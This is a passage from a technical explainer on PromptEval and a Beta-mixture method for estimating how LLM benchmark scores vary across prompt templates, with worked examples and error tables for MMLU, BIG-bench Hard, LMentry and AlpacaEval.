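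The estimated score of a template combines its observed answers with predictions for the rest of its row. If $\lambda_i = |\mathcal{J}_i|/J$ is the share of questions already run under template $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat S_i = \lambda_i \times \frac{1}{|\mathcal{J}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}_i} Y_{ij} \;+\; (1-\lambda_i)\times\frac{1}{J-|\mathcal{J}_i|}\sum_{j\notin\mathcal{J}_i}\hat p_{ij}.$$

The left-hand part is the average of the observed answers and the right-hand part is the average prediction, each weighted by its share of the questions. With the Rasch model, this is the performance-IRT estimator, or pIRT. Maia Polo and colleagues call the version with covariates X-pIRT.

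Suppose a template has run on 8 of the 227 questions and got 6 right, and the mean prediction for the other 219 is 0.68. Then $\lambda_i = 8/227$, or 0.035, and

$$\hat S_i = 0.035 \times 0.75 + 0.965 \times 0.68 \approx 0.68.$$

The plain average would have been 0.75. If the mean prediction stayed at 0.68, eight correct answers would give an estimate of 0.69 and none would give 0.66, so a template's own answers have little direct effect on its estimate. They affect it more through the fitted model, especially in the Rasch version, where they determine the template's ability. In the covariate version, they are only 8 of the 800 answers used to fit the shared coefficients.

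If the true abilities and difficulties were known, this formula would give the conditional expectation of the template score, which is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. PromptEval uses fitted values instead, so its estimate is only approximately optimal.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) originally developed pIRT in *tinyBenchmarks* to estimate a new language model's score on a large benchmark from about 100 questions. They first estimated the properties of every question from the published results of other language models, using nearly 300 models for MMLU. PromptEval instead estimates both difficulties and abilities from the same few hundred cells. An evaluator can therefore use it on a benchmark with no earlier results, but has far less data on each question.

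### From template scores to quantiles

PromptEval substitutes the estimated scores $\hat S_i$ for the true scores $S_i$ in the definitions of $F$ and $Q$, which gives the estimates $\hat F$ and $\hat Q$. For example, if five templates have estimated scores of 0.68, 0.74, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.70, the estimated median is 0.70.

Maia Polo and colleagues measure the error of the whole distribution with the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap between the sorted true scores $S_{(i)}$ and the sorted estimates $\hat S_{(i)}$:

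$$W_1(F,\hat F) = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left|S_{(i)}-\hat S_{(i)}\right|.$$

The Wasserstein-1 error is computed from sorted scores, so it doesn't depend on which template has which score. If two templates score 0.60 and 0.80 and their estimates are swapped, the error is zero. An accurate estimate of the distribution may therefore be a poor guide to which template to use.

A distribution of expected scores is also slightly narrower than one of actual scores, because PromptEval fills each empty cell with a probability such as 0.7, whereas the real result would be 0 or 1. In the running example, the chance variation in those real results gives each template's actual score an extra standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.05/227}$, or 1.5 points. If the actual scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across templates, the expected scores have one of about 2.6 points, even when $\theta$ and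 $\beta$ are known perfectly. The gap shrinks as the benchmark gets longer.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Some benchmarks give partial credit, so a cell can hold 0.4 or 0.9. PromptEval needs zeros and ones, so Maia Polo and colleagues suggest turning every score at or above a threshold $c$ into 1 and the rest into 0. They take the rule for choosing $c$ from *tinyBenchmarks*, which uses results from other language models to pick the threshold that keeps the total score about the same. For example, the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 add up to 3, so three of them should become 1. A threshold of 0.5 does this and keeps the average at 0.6.

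The rule preserves the average over the data used to set the threshold, but not necessarily the average of each template. With a threshold below 0.6, for example, a better template could raise every score of 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the thresholded scores. Maia Polo and colleagues mention an alternative model for continuous scores based on the beta distribution.

They tried thresholding on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which one language model judges the responses of others. The 100 templates were instructions to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the threshold was 0.5. They fitted PromptEval to thresholded scores but compared its estimates with the original scores, so any distortion from thresholding counted as error. PromptEval was still much more accurate than plain averages, using about 2% of the 80,500 cells.

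### The consistency theorem

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that PromptEval is consistent when abilities and difficulties are linear functions of covariates. As the numbers of templates and questions both grow without limit, the error of any quantile tends to zero in probability, and so does the Wasserstein-1 error. In other words, for any margin one cares to name, the chance of an error larger than that margin goes to zero. The theorem has three conditions:

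- The covariates are bounded, so no template or question has a feature vector longer than some fixed limit.
- Every template has the same number $m$ of questions still to be predicted, and $m$ grows faster than the logarithm of the number of templates.
- The model is correct for some true values of $\psi$ and $\gamma$, and the fitted values converge to them.

The condition on $m$ is easy to meet, since a small budget leaves most questions unseen. The number of evaluated cells must also grow without limit, but their share of the table may shrink to zero.

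The proof first separates errors in the fitted probabilities from the randomness of the unseen answers. Since the covariates are bounded, a small error in $\psi$ causes only a small error in any template's ability, and a small error in $\gamma$ causes only a small error in any example's difficulty. If every ability and difficulty is within 0.1 of its true value, the difference between them is off by at most 0.2. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so no predicted probability is off by more than $0.2/4$, or 5 percentage points.

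To bound the luck, Maia Polo and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expectation. Adding up the bound over all $I$ templates gives

$$P(\text{some template is off by } \varepsilon \text{ or more}) \le 2I e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

The condition on $m$ ensures that this goes to zero. With 100 templates and 219 unseen questions, the chance that at least one template is off by 15 points or more is at most about 1%. At 10 points, the formula gives 2.5, which is not a useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1. With 14,000 unseen questions, the bound is 0.3% even at 2 points.

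When both kinds of error are small, every estimated template score is close to its true value. Changing each score slightly can't change the fifth-lowest score or the median much, so the estimated quantiles are also close to the true ones. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average error over all quantiles, so it goes to zero as the two kinds of error do.

Much depends on the assumption that the fitted values converge. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that this is well known for logistic regression when the number of covariates is fixed. But in their experiments each question has its own difficulty parameter, so the number of covariates grows with the benchmark and the standard result doesn't directly apply. For each fitted difficulty to converge, the evaluator would have to run each question under more and more templates, far beyond the three or four in the example.

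The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so evaluators can't use it to work out how much doubling the budget would reduce the error, or how many calls they need for an error of 2 points. They have to rely on errors measured on tables where every pair was run.

PromptEval also doesn't provide a confidence interval. If the estimated 5% quantile is 61%, the output doesn't show whether 55% would also be plausible. Tironi and colleagues derive intervals from a different statistical model, but these are for the chance of success over repeated attempts, not for quantiles over templates.

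### When a template helps on some questions and hurts on others

The theorem applies only if the statistical model is correct, and the assumption most likely to fail is that a better template is better on every question. Suppose half the questions are calculations and half test recall. Under most templates, the language model gets 90% of the calculations and 50% of the recall questions right. One unusual template reverses these rates. All templates have a true score of 70%, but the fitted difficulties mostly reflect the usual templates, so recall questions count as hard.

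The table shows the estimates for the unusual template, assuming that its observed results match its true rates and that the fitted difficulties are those of the usual templates.

| Its eight questions | Plain average | Rasch prediction | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 calculation, 4 recall | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 calculation, 6 recall | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| 6 calculation, 2 recall | 60% | 48% | 70% |

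If the template happens to draw six recall questions, it seems to do very well on hard material, and correcting for difficulty raises an estimate that was already too high. Drawing six calculations causes the opposite error. Templates like this one would widen the estimated distribution at both ends.

More questions per template reduce this error in the Rasch version. On the questions that were run, its predictions add up to the template's actual number of correct answers, and a large random sample has a mix of questions close to that of the whole benchmark. The covariate version's predictions don't have to match that total, because a template's own answers don't determine its ability. Results from Tironi and colleagues fit this explanation. On LMentry, the error of X-pIRT stayed at about 5.1 points as the budget rose from 600 to 1,500 cells, while the error of pIRT fell from 7.4 to 4.8 points.

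In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo and colleagues had already warned that a wrong IRT model can cause a bias that more data does not remove. They proposed mixing in the plain average with a weight of

$$w = \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2/n + b^2},$$

where $b$ is the estimated bias of the IRT predictions, $\sigma^2$ the variance of single answers and $n$ the number of questions seen. With a bias of 5 points and a variance of 0.21, the plain average gets 9% of the weight at 8 questions and 54% at 100. PromptEval has no such adjustment and weights the observed answers only by their share of the benchmark. At eight questions per template, the adjustment would make little difference. It would matter more on a large budget, but estimating the bias requires results from other language models.

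Maia Polo and colleagues checked, for each of 15 language models, whether the same templates did well across the 57 MMLU subjects. Kendall's W was below 0.2 for ten of the models and highest for Gemma-7B-it, at 0.45. Chance lowers these figures, since a few lucky answers can reorder templates of nearly equal quality, but unrelated rankings would average only about 0.02. So for most models, some templates tend to do better across subjects, but the tendency is weak. Maia Polo and colleagues fit PromptEval separately to each subject, so a template can have a high ability in law and a low one in physics. An evaluator who fit all 14,000 questions together would have to give each template a single ability for every subject.

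## How accurate is PromptEval at a given budget?

Maia Polo and colleagues measured PromptEval's accuracy on three benchmarks. They gave the method a small part of each full table of results and compared the distribution it estimated with the true one.

| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Templates per task | Questions per task | 200 cells as a share of the average table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 57 subjects | 100 | About 246 on average | 0.81% |
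| BIG-bench Hard | 11 | 15 | 136 to 188 | 100 | 1.15% |
| LMentry | 16 | 10 | 226 to 259 | 26 to 100 | 0.88% |

Each pairing of a model with a task has its own table, for 1,180 tables in all. PromptEval was tested on samples of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 cells from each table, drawn by two-way balanced sampling. Each draw was repeated with five random seeds, and the errors were averaged. PromptEval was compared only with the plain average of each template's observed answers in the same cells.

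### Error over the whole distribution

Even the Rasch version was generally much more accurate than plain averages, and the versions with template covariates did best. When Tironi and colleagues later re-tested PromptEval on the same MMLU tables, the covariate version had an average Wasserstein-1 error of 5.9 points at 300 cells per subject, 3.0 at 600 and 1.05 at 1,500. The Rasch version's error was still 3.1 points at 1,500.

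A larger budget reduces error more on some benchmarks than on others. In the re-test, the covariate version's error on BIG-bench Hard fell only from 2.4 points at 600 cells to 2.1 at 1,500, and it barely fell on LMentry either.

Plain averages are also a weak baseline. In the running example with eight answers per template, their Wasserstein-1 error is about 11 points. This assumes bell-shaped distributions with the same centre, for which the error is about 0.8 times the difference between the standard deviations.

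### The median and the extreme quantiles

Maia Polo and colleagues found that 200 cells were enough for the covariate versions to estimate central quantiles such as the median accurately. The 5% and 95% quantiles usually needed more cells.

The difference arises because the median depends mainly on the overall accuracy level, and every observed answer helps estimate it. The extreme quantiles also depend on the width of the distribution, which noise in the fitted coefficients inflates. The rough formula given earlier, $\sqrt{0.05 \times 25/n}$ for 25 template coefficients and $n$ cells, shows how large this effect can be. In the running example, the true median is 70% and the true 5% quantile is 65%.

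| Cells | Typical error in a template's score | Estimated median | Estimated 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.9 points | 70% | 56% |
| 400 | 5.6 points | 70% | 60% |
| 800 | 4.0 points | 70% | 62% |
| 1,600 | 2.8 points | 70% | 63% |

The calculation assumes that the question difficulties are known and that the covariates capture everything relevant about a template, so the real figures will differ. But the experiments show the same pattern, in which the median is estimated well even at the smallest budgets and estimates of the extreme quantiles improve slowly as the budget grows.

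The average error therefore understates the error at the ends of the distribution. If an estimated bell curve has the right centre but the wrong width, its 5% and 95% quantiles are each off by about twice the Wasserstein-1 error. If the curve is too wide, an average error of 3 points would mean an error of about 6 points at each end, and the evaluator would overstate the gap between poor and good templates by about 12 points.

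Maia Polo and colleagues describe evaluating 200 cells instead of the full table as a more than hundredfold reduction in evaluations in most cases. The full table is about 123 times as large on MMLU, 114 times on LMentry and 87 times on BIG-bench Hard. The comparison is with an evaluator who would otherwise run the full table, but most evaluators run only one template.

### What two single-template evaluations buy

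The best-known claim about PromptEval comes from the summary of Maia Polo and colleagues' paper, which states that the method can accurately estimate quantiles of a model's MMLU score across 100 templates with a budget equal to two single-template evaluations.

Evaluating one template on all of MMLU takes about 14,000 calls. The smallest budget in the experiments, 200 cells in each of 57 subjects, is 11,400 calls, or about 0.8 times a single-template evaluation. The largest is about 6.5 times a single-template evaluation. A budget equal to two single-template evaluations is about 28,000 calls, or 2% of the full table. Divided evenly among the subjects, that is about 490 cells each, which gives about five answers per template and, in an average subject, two per question.

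An evaluator who used the same budget to run two templates in full would know those two scores exactly and nothing about the other 98. The chance that at least one of the two was among the five worst templates would be only about 10%.

At that budget, the accuracy of the estimates depends on the quantile. In the re-test, the covariate version's average error was between 5.9 points (at 300 cells) and 3.0 points (at 600). That is compatible with a good estimate of the median, but it is hard to call the 5% and 95% quantile estimates accurate. With a budget of four evaluations, or about 980 cells per subject, the average error was below 2 points. The original paper's conclusion is more cautious than its summary and gives a budget of two to four evaluations. The upper end looks like the safer guide for anyone who wants to publish a 5% quantile.

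The experiments behind these figures also concern quantiles within single subjects. To estimate the distribution of overall MMLU scores, a leaderboard has to average each template's estimated scores over the 57 subjects and then sort the averages. It should not average the 57 estimates of the 5% quantile, because that would describe a template that scores at the 5% quantile in every subject. Different templates do badly in different subjects, so the pool may not contain such a template.

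### How much templates matter on MMLU

Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, Falcon and Flan-T5. For most of these models, the best and worst templates within a subject were about 10 points apart on average.

The spread was much smaller over the whole benchmark. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template, so any one template would have been enough to identify which of these models had the highest overall score.

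The spread shrinks in the overall score because a template that loses points in law may gain them in physics. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, gives a rough estimate of how much. If all subjects had equal weight and similar spreads, the spread of the overall score would be about $\sqrt{W}$ times the spread within a subject. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, W was 0.10, so a 10-point spread within subjects would become about 3 points overall. For Gemma-7B-it, which had the highest W at 0.45, it would become nearly 7 points.

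Part of the spread within subjects may come from which questions each template happens to suit, rather than from some templates being better in general. If any two templates disagree on 10% of the questions, as in the running example, but none is better in general, each template's score in a subject with 246 questions would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.05/246}$, or 1.4 points. The best and worst of 100 such templates would be about 7 points apart. These differences are real for those 246 questions, but they give no reason to expect the same template to score highest on new ones.

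Which templates are good depends largely on the model, so an evaluator can't rely on a template for one model because it worked well with another. For Gemma-7B-it and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two models with the most consistent rankings across subjects, the top templates contained many commas, and the best-ranked one had a comma after nearly every word of the instruction. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the commas may help the model separate the parts of the prompt, but they did not test this.

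For three of the models, they also compared templates that differed in one, two or three formatting choices. If the effects of the choices added up, templates that differed in more choices should have had more different scores. They found no significant relationship, although for two of the models, templates that differed in only one choice did seem to score slightly more alike. This suggests some caution about covariates built from formatting choices, because a linear model can capture only effects that add up.

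### A stricter comparison

The size of the spread matters for judging PromptEval's errors. If 100 scores follow a bell curve and the extremes are 10 points apart, their standard deviation is about 2 points. An evaluator could ignore templates, take the overall share of correct answers in 600 balanced cells, and assign it to all 100 templates. That share would typically be within about a point of the true mean, and the Wasserstein-1 error would be about 2 points, compared with an average of 3.0 for the covariate version of PromptEval at the same budget.

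The comparison is rough because the average of 3.0 includes a few very large subjects with high errors, as well as model and subject pairs with spreads far above 10 points, where a single score for all templates would do badly. Still, Maia Polo and colleagues compared PromptEval only with plain averages, which exaggerate the differences between templates, and not with an estimate that assumes no differences. Beating plain averages by a wide margin at a small budget is therefore weak evidence that PromptEval accurately estimates how much the templates differ. The evidence is better at 1,500 cells, where the covariate version's error of 1.05 points is well below the roughly 1.7 that a single shared score would give.

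### Where the gain is smaller

Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a random fifth of the templates, which left 20 on MMLU. PromptEval still beat plain averages, but by less. With 800 cells and 20 templates, each template has 40 answers instead of eight, so the noise in its plain average falls from 16 points to about 7. The covariates also help less, because describing 20 templates with 25 numbers saves nothing over giving each template its own ability parameter.

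Subjects with many questions are a more serious problem. Errors were much higher on some MMLU subjects than on others, whereas they were fairly uniform across tasks on BIG-bench Hard and LMentry, where no task has more than 100 questions. The colour scale on the chart of MMLU errors by model and subject goes up to 30 points, twice as high as the scale for BIG-bench Hard. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the higher errors to the number of questions and recommend larger budgets for such subjects.

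The largest MMLU subject has 1,534 questions, so a budget of 200 cells leaves at least 87% of its questions with no answer under any template. The likelihood doesn't depend on the difficulty of an unanswered question, so the predictions for most of the table depend on the difficulty the software assigns by default. A budget of 1,600 cells provides about one answer per question in this subject, compared with 16 in a subject with 100 questions.

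Dividing the calls in proportion to the number of questions only partly solves the problem, because small subjects would get too few. With a budget of two evaluations, the largest subject would get about 3,070 calls, but a subject with 100 questions would get only 200, or two per template. Small subjects need a minimum budget because every subject has the same number of template coefficients.

The gain also depends on the covariates. Hand-coded features did poorly on LMentry, so pretrained embeddings are the better default for a pool of paraphrases.

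### The price of fine-tuned embeddings

Some of the further gains from the fine-tuned BERT embeddings come at extreme quantiles and small budgets, where PromptEval is least accurate, but the embeddings require a lot of computation. Training took 70 hours on several data-centre GPUs, and the search for good training settings took about another 350. A 32-core machine without GPUs could produce all the other results for one benchmark in three to six hours.

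Producing the MMLU training data took even more computation, about eight million calls. If better embeddings saved one single-template evaluation, or 14,000 calls, on each new model, an evaluator would have to test nearly 600 models to save that many. Maia Polo and colleagues released their MMLU results, so an evaluator who adopts the same 100 templates can reuse them, but one with a different pool would have to collect new training data.

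### Templates for a judge

PromptEval can also measure how much a score depends on the instructions given to a model that grades answers. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 experiment, the evaluated models' prompts stayed the same while the instructions to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, changed. Maia Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions, then removed those that were too similar, leaving 100. The judge scored four models of similar ability, and each model's score was its win rate against a reference model.

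With 805 questions, the budget of 1,600 calls per model was almost exactly the price of two single-template evaluations. These were the Wasserstein-1 errors, in percentage points:

| Judged model | Plain averages | Rasch version | Pretrained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command | 6.6 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 6.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 7.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

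The errors with embeddings are well below the MMLU errors when both budgets equal the same number of single-template evaluations. One reason is that each template had 16 answers here, compared with about five in an MMLU subject. A budget of two single-template evaluations therefore provides different amounts of information on different benchmarks, and the number of answers per template is a better guide to accuracy than the number of single-template evaluations.

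Some judge templates raised the scores of all four models, and others lowered them all. The size of the shift differed between models, though, because the ranking changed under 36% of the templates. The models were close in ability, so small differences were enough to reorder them, and removing similar templates probably made the pool more varied than the instructions evaluators normally use. Even so, using the same judge instructions for every model does not guarantee a fair ranking.

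### Newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be less sensitive to templates, as Epoch AI judges reasoning models to be on simple benchmarks. If a model's true scores varied less across templates, the noise in the estimated coefficients would not shrink to match, so the extreme quantiles would be harder to estimate relative to their distance from the median. But a model that gets 95% of the questions right produces less noisy answers than one that gets 70%. The published errors are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

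The re-test doesn't provide independent confirmation either, because it used the same tables and Maia Polo is an author of both papers. PromptEval is available in PromptBench, a software library for evaluating language models, so other groups can apply it without writing their own code. They can also check its accuracy on a current model. A full table for a subject with 100 questions and 100 templates takes 10,000 calls, fewer than one ordinary MMLU run. An evaluator can then hide most of the cells, run PromptEval on the rest, and measure the error directly.

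## Can the distribution be fitted without scoring each template?

PromptEval estimates a score for every template and then sorts the scores to find the quantiles. An evaluator who wants only the distribution can fit a curve to the whole pool of templates without estimating each one's score. Tironi and colleagues do this with a mixture of Beta distributions. Their method uses only the number of questions asked and the number answered correctly for each template, so it needs no text embeddings or estimates of question difficulty.

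### A curve for the whole pool

A Beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. It has two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, with

$$\text{mean } \mu = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{a+b+1}.$$

For a given mean, a larger sum $a+b$ makes the curve narrower. Beta(140, 60) has a mean of $140/200 = 0.70$ and a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3/201 \approx 0.00104$. Its standard deviation is about 0.032, or 3 points, so it describes a pool like the one in the running example. Its 5% and 95% quantiles are about 65% and 75%.

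Tironi and colleagues assume that each template $i$ has a hidden success probability $\pi_i$, which is the chance of a correct answer to any question under that template. If the evaluator runs $n_i$ questions and $y_i$ answers are correct, the model is

$$\pi_i \sim \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\text{Beta}(a_h, b_h), \qquad y_i \mid \pi_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \pi_i),$$

where the weights $w_h$ add up to one. A second component helps when the pool contains two distinct groups. For example, most templates might score about 70% while a fifth of them use a format that lowers the score to 10%. A single Beta curve can't have peaks at both values.

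The evaluator never observes $\pi_i$, so the fit averages over every value it could take. The probability of $y_i$ correct answers is then

$$P(y_i) = \binom{n_i}{y_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\frac{B(a_h+y_i,\; b_h+n_i-y_i)}{B(a_h,b_h)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, which standard software can compute. Multiplying these probabilities over all templates gives the marginal likelihood, and the fitted parameters are the ones that make it largest.

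To choose the number of components, Tironi and colleagues fit one, two, three and four and keep the fit with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + (3H-1)\log N.$$

$L$ is the maximised likelihood, $3H-1$ the number of free parameters and $N$ the number of templates with at least one answer. With 100 templates, an extra component must raise the log-likelihood by at least 6.9 to justify its three parameters. The number of answers per template also limits how many components can be fitted. Three answers per template are enough to determine the two parameters of a single Beta curve, but a mixture of two curves has five parameters and needs at least five answers per template. The search takes at most 1.4 seconds on one processor core.

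### Removing the sampling noise

In the running example, with eight answers per template on a very large benchmark, the plain averages have a standard deviation of 16.5 points, and chance alone would produce 16.2. The binomial part of the model covers the chance variation, so the Beta curve only has to account for the remaining standard deviation of $\sqrt{16.5^2-16.2^2}$, or about 3 points.

A curve that is too wide has a lower likelihood because it predicts too many perfect results. If the success probabilities themselves had a standard deviation of 16 points, about 15 of the 100 templates would get all eight questions right. Under Beta(140, 60), about six would. Observing six perfect results is therefore evidence against the wide curve.

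The evaluator should read the quantiles from the fitted curve, because correcting each template's score individually would give quantiles that are far too close together. Under Beta(140, 60), the best estimate of a template's success probability after eight answers is $(140+y_i)/208$, which is 71% if all eight are right and 67% if all eight are wrong. These estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

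The method removes the systematic inflation, but the estimated width can still be far off. With 100 templates and eight answers per template, if every template had exactly a 70% chance of success, the expected number of templates with all eight answers right would be 5.8, compared with 6.1 under Beta(140, 60), a difference too small to detect. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the estimated variance of $\pi_i$ is about four times the true variance. The fitted curve would have almost no width in roughly four samples out of ten, while an estimate one standard error too high would imply a standard deviation of 7 points instead of 3. With 100 answers per template, or 10,000 calls, the estimated standard deviation would usually fall between about 2.5 and 3.9 points.

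### Success probabilities and benchmark scores

The fitted curve describes success probabilities, not scores on a particular set of questions. Chance adds $\mathbb{E}[\pi_i(1-\pi_i)]/J$ to the variance of scores on $J$ questions, by the variance formula given at the start. For Beta(140, 60), this noise is negligible on a benchmark with 14,000 questions. On a task with 100 questions, it raises the standard deviation from 3.2 to 5.6 points and lowers the 5% quantile from about 65% to 61%. The 61% figure applies to scores from a full run of those 100 questions, while the 65% figure is more relevant for predicting how a poor template would do on many new questions of the same kind.

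Like that formula, the mixture treats all questions as equally hard for a given template. This causes little error in the estimated mean if the evaluator draws questions at random for each template, because each answer's chance of being correct then equals the template score, however much the questions vary in difficulty.

The estimated width is more prone to error. In the running example, the benchmark has 200 questions and the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the questions were equally hard and the answers independent, luck alone would make the scores of equally good templates vary by $\sqrt{0.21/200}$, or 3.2 points. That would account for the whole spread, so the fit would tend to put every success probability near 70%. But any two templates agree on 90% of the questions, so luck contributes only about 1.6 points, and most of the spread comes from real differences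 between templates.

For benchmark scores, the evaluator can largely correct the error by adding the noise term back to the fitted variance, because the fit subtracts too much noise. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points, close to the true 3. Tironi and colleagues compared the uncorrected curve with the benchmark scores, so the correction might lower some of their reported errors.

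Ignoring difficulty also wastes information. In the running example, accurate difficulty estimates would halve the noise in each template's average, as would collecting four times as many answers.

The evaluator also needs to avoid giving every template the same few questions, because the likelihood treats all answers as independent. If the templates shared eight questions, the 800 answers would be related, and the likelihood would imply an error in the mean of about 1.6 points when the true error is 14.

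### The comparison with PromptEval

Tironi and colleagues tested the mixture on the 1,180 tables used to evaluate PromptEval, with three random draws of cells from each. They compared it with pIRT, the Rasch version of PromptEval, and X-pIRT, the version with covariates. All three methods used the same cells. These are the average Wasserstein-1 errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Method | 300 cells | 600 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
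|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | pIRT | 8.53 | 5.31 | 4.30 | 3.66 | 3.11 |
| MMLU | X-pIRT | 5.90 | 2.99 | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| MMLU | Mixture | 3.68 | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.49 |
| BIG-bench Hard | pIRT | 8.67 | 7.78 | 6.73 | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| BIG-bench Hard | X-pIRT | 3.70 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| BIG-bench Hard | Mixture | 5.25 | 3.80 | 3.28 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| LMentry | pIRT | 8.91 | 7.44 | 6.82 | 5.75 | 4.84 |
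| LMentry | X-pIRT | 5.51 | 5.14 | 5.12 | 5.09 | 5.08 |
| LMentry | Mixture | 6.58 | 4.48 | 3.88 | 3.62 | 3.20 |

The mixture had a lower average error than pIRT on every benchmark at every budget, by 46% on average. At 300 cells, it did better on 93% of the individual MMLU tables, 88% of the BIG-bench Hard tables and 81% of the LMentry tables. The largest gains were at the 5% and 95% quantiles, where noise causes the most error. However, pIRT was more accurate for the 5% quantile on LMentry at every budget.

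X-pIRT had the lowest error at every budget on BIG-bench Hard, but on MMLU only from 900 cells upward. The number of answers per question may explain why it needed more cells on MMLU. An MMLU subject has about 246 questions on average, so 300 cells provide little more than one answer per question, which is too few to estimate difficulty, while 900 cells provide nearly four. BIG-bench Hard has 100 questions per task, so even the smallest budget of 300 cells provides three answers per question.

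For the mixture, the number of answers per template matters more. A template with one answer provides no information about the width of the distribution, because the chance of a correct answer depends only on the distribution's mean. With 300 cells, there are three answers per template on MMLU, about two on BIG-bench Hard and little more than one on LMentry. The mixture's errors rise in the same order, although the benchmarks also differ in how much their templates vary.

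The stricter comparison used earlier for PromptEval, which gives every template the same estimated score, would leave an error on MMLU of about 2 points at 600 cells and 1.7 at 1,500. The mixture's errors were 2.42 and 1.49, so most of its advantage over pIRT on MMLU could come from exaggerating the differences between templates less, not from measuring them well. This comparison is as rough as it was for PromptEval.

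### Why X-pIRT's error stays high on LMentry

Evaluating five times as many cells on LMentry reduced X-pIRT's error by only 8%. If the error came mainly from chance, it should have fallen by more than half. The statistical model probably does not fit these templates, which would cause a bias that extra data can't remove. This is an inference from the errors, since Tironi and colleagues did not test the cause.

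The template features are the most likely problem. pIRT doesn't use them but otherwise makes the same assumptions as X-pIRT, and its error kept falling until it was slightly lower. The hand-coded features that Maia Polo and colleagues tried had already done poorly on LMentry, though pretrained embeddings worked better.

An evaluator could test this explanation by letting each template's ability differ from the value its features predict, while penalizing large differences. If the features are causing the error, the error should then fall as the budget grows.

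### Choosing a method

The mixture is a good choice when the evaluator wants only the distribution and has at least about three answers per template but too few per question to estimate difficulties. It is also safer when nobody has checked whether the available template features predict performance. X-pIRT is preferable when the features are informative and each question has several answers, as on BIG-bench Hard. It also estimates a score for each template, which an evaluator needs to choose among them.

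Plain pIRT offers little benefit for estimating the distribution as a whole, except at the 5% quantile on LMentry. Once the evaluator has run nearly every question under every template, the plain averages are accurate enough that none of these models is needed.

Fitting both the mixture and X-pIRT to the same answers takes almost no extra computation. If their 5% quantiles differ by several points, the evaluator should collect more data before publishing either estimate. If they agree, that is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both methods could make the same error.

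### Borrowing from other language models

All three methods can work from one language model's answers, but other models' results could add information about the questions, which is scarcest at small budgets. Maia Polo and colleagues tried an early form of this in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024). They used results from eight LLaMA models under 15 instruction templates on 750 questions from ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. They fitted an IRT model to some of these results, then used it to predict scores for other combinations of language model and template from a few answers each.

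In one test, they fitted the IRT model to language models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and predicted the scores of those with 65 billion. In another, they held out half the templates. They considered the results promising, but the experiment covered only one family of language models on one dataset. The same questions may be hard for both smaller and larger LLaMA models, which would make the larger models' scores easier to predict than those of an unrelated model.

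*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests 11 methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a few questions. Most of the methods also use other models' results. The study is about the choice of questions and does not vary the templates. It uses 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each, and allows 50 questions for each new model. In one setting, the new models were chosen at random. In the other, the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%.

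| Method | Error for similar models | Error for stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRT predictions from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| IRT blended with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Bias-corrected predictions (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Almost every method that was more accurate than the random-sample average for similar models was less accurate than it for stronger ones. Using 100 questions, *tinyBenchmarks* had reported errors of about 2 points on newer models, but a newer model is not necessarily stronger than all earlier ones. The paper had also warned that a rapid increase in capabilities might cause errors like those for stronger models.

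The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which beat the random-sample average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the harder setting. It predicts the result on every question and then corrects the average prediction using the questions the evaluator has run:

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat p_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}}(Y_j-\hat p_j),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the random sample of $n$ questions. If the predictions average 60% over the benchmark and 58% on the sample, but the model gets 66% of the sample right, the estimate is $60+8$, or 68%. Poor predictions therefore reduce the precision but do not cause a lasting bias.

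The gain was small. For stronger models, averaging over 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50. For similar models, the best method had an average error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while the random sample had 3.3 with 100. These errors don't support Zhang and colleagues' statement that doubling the random sample also beats every method for similar models.

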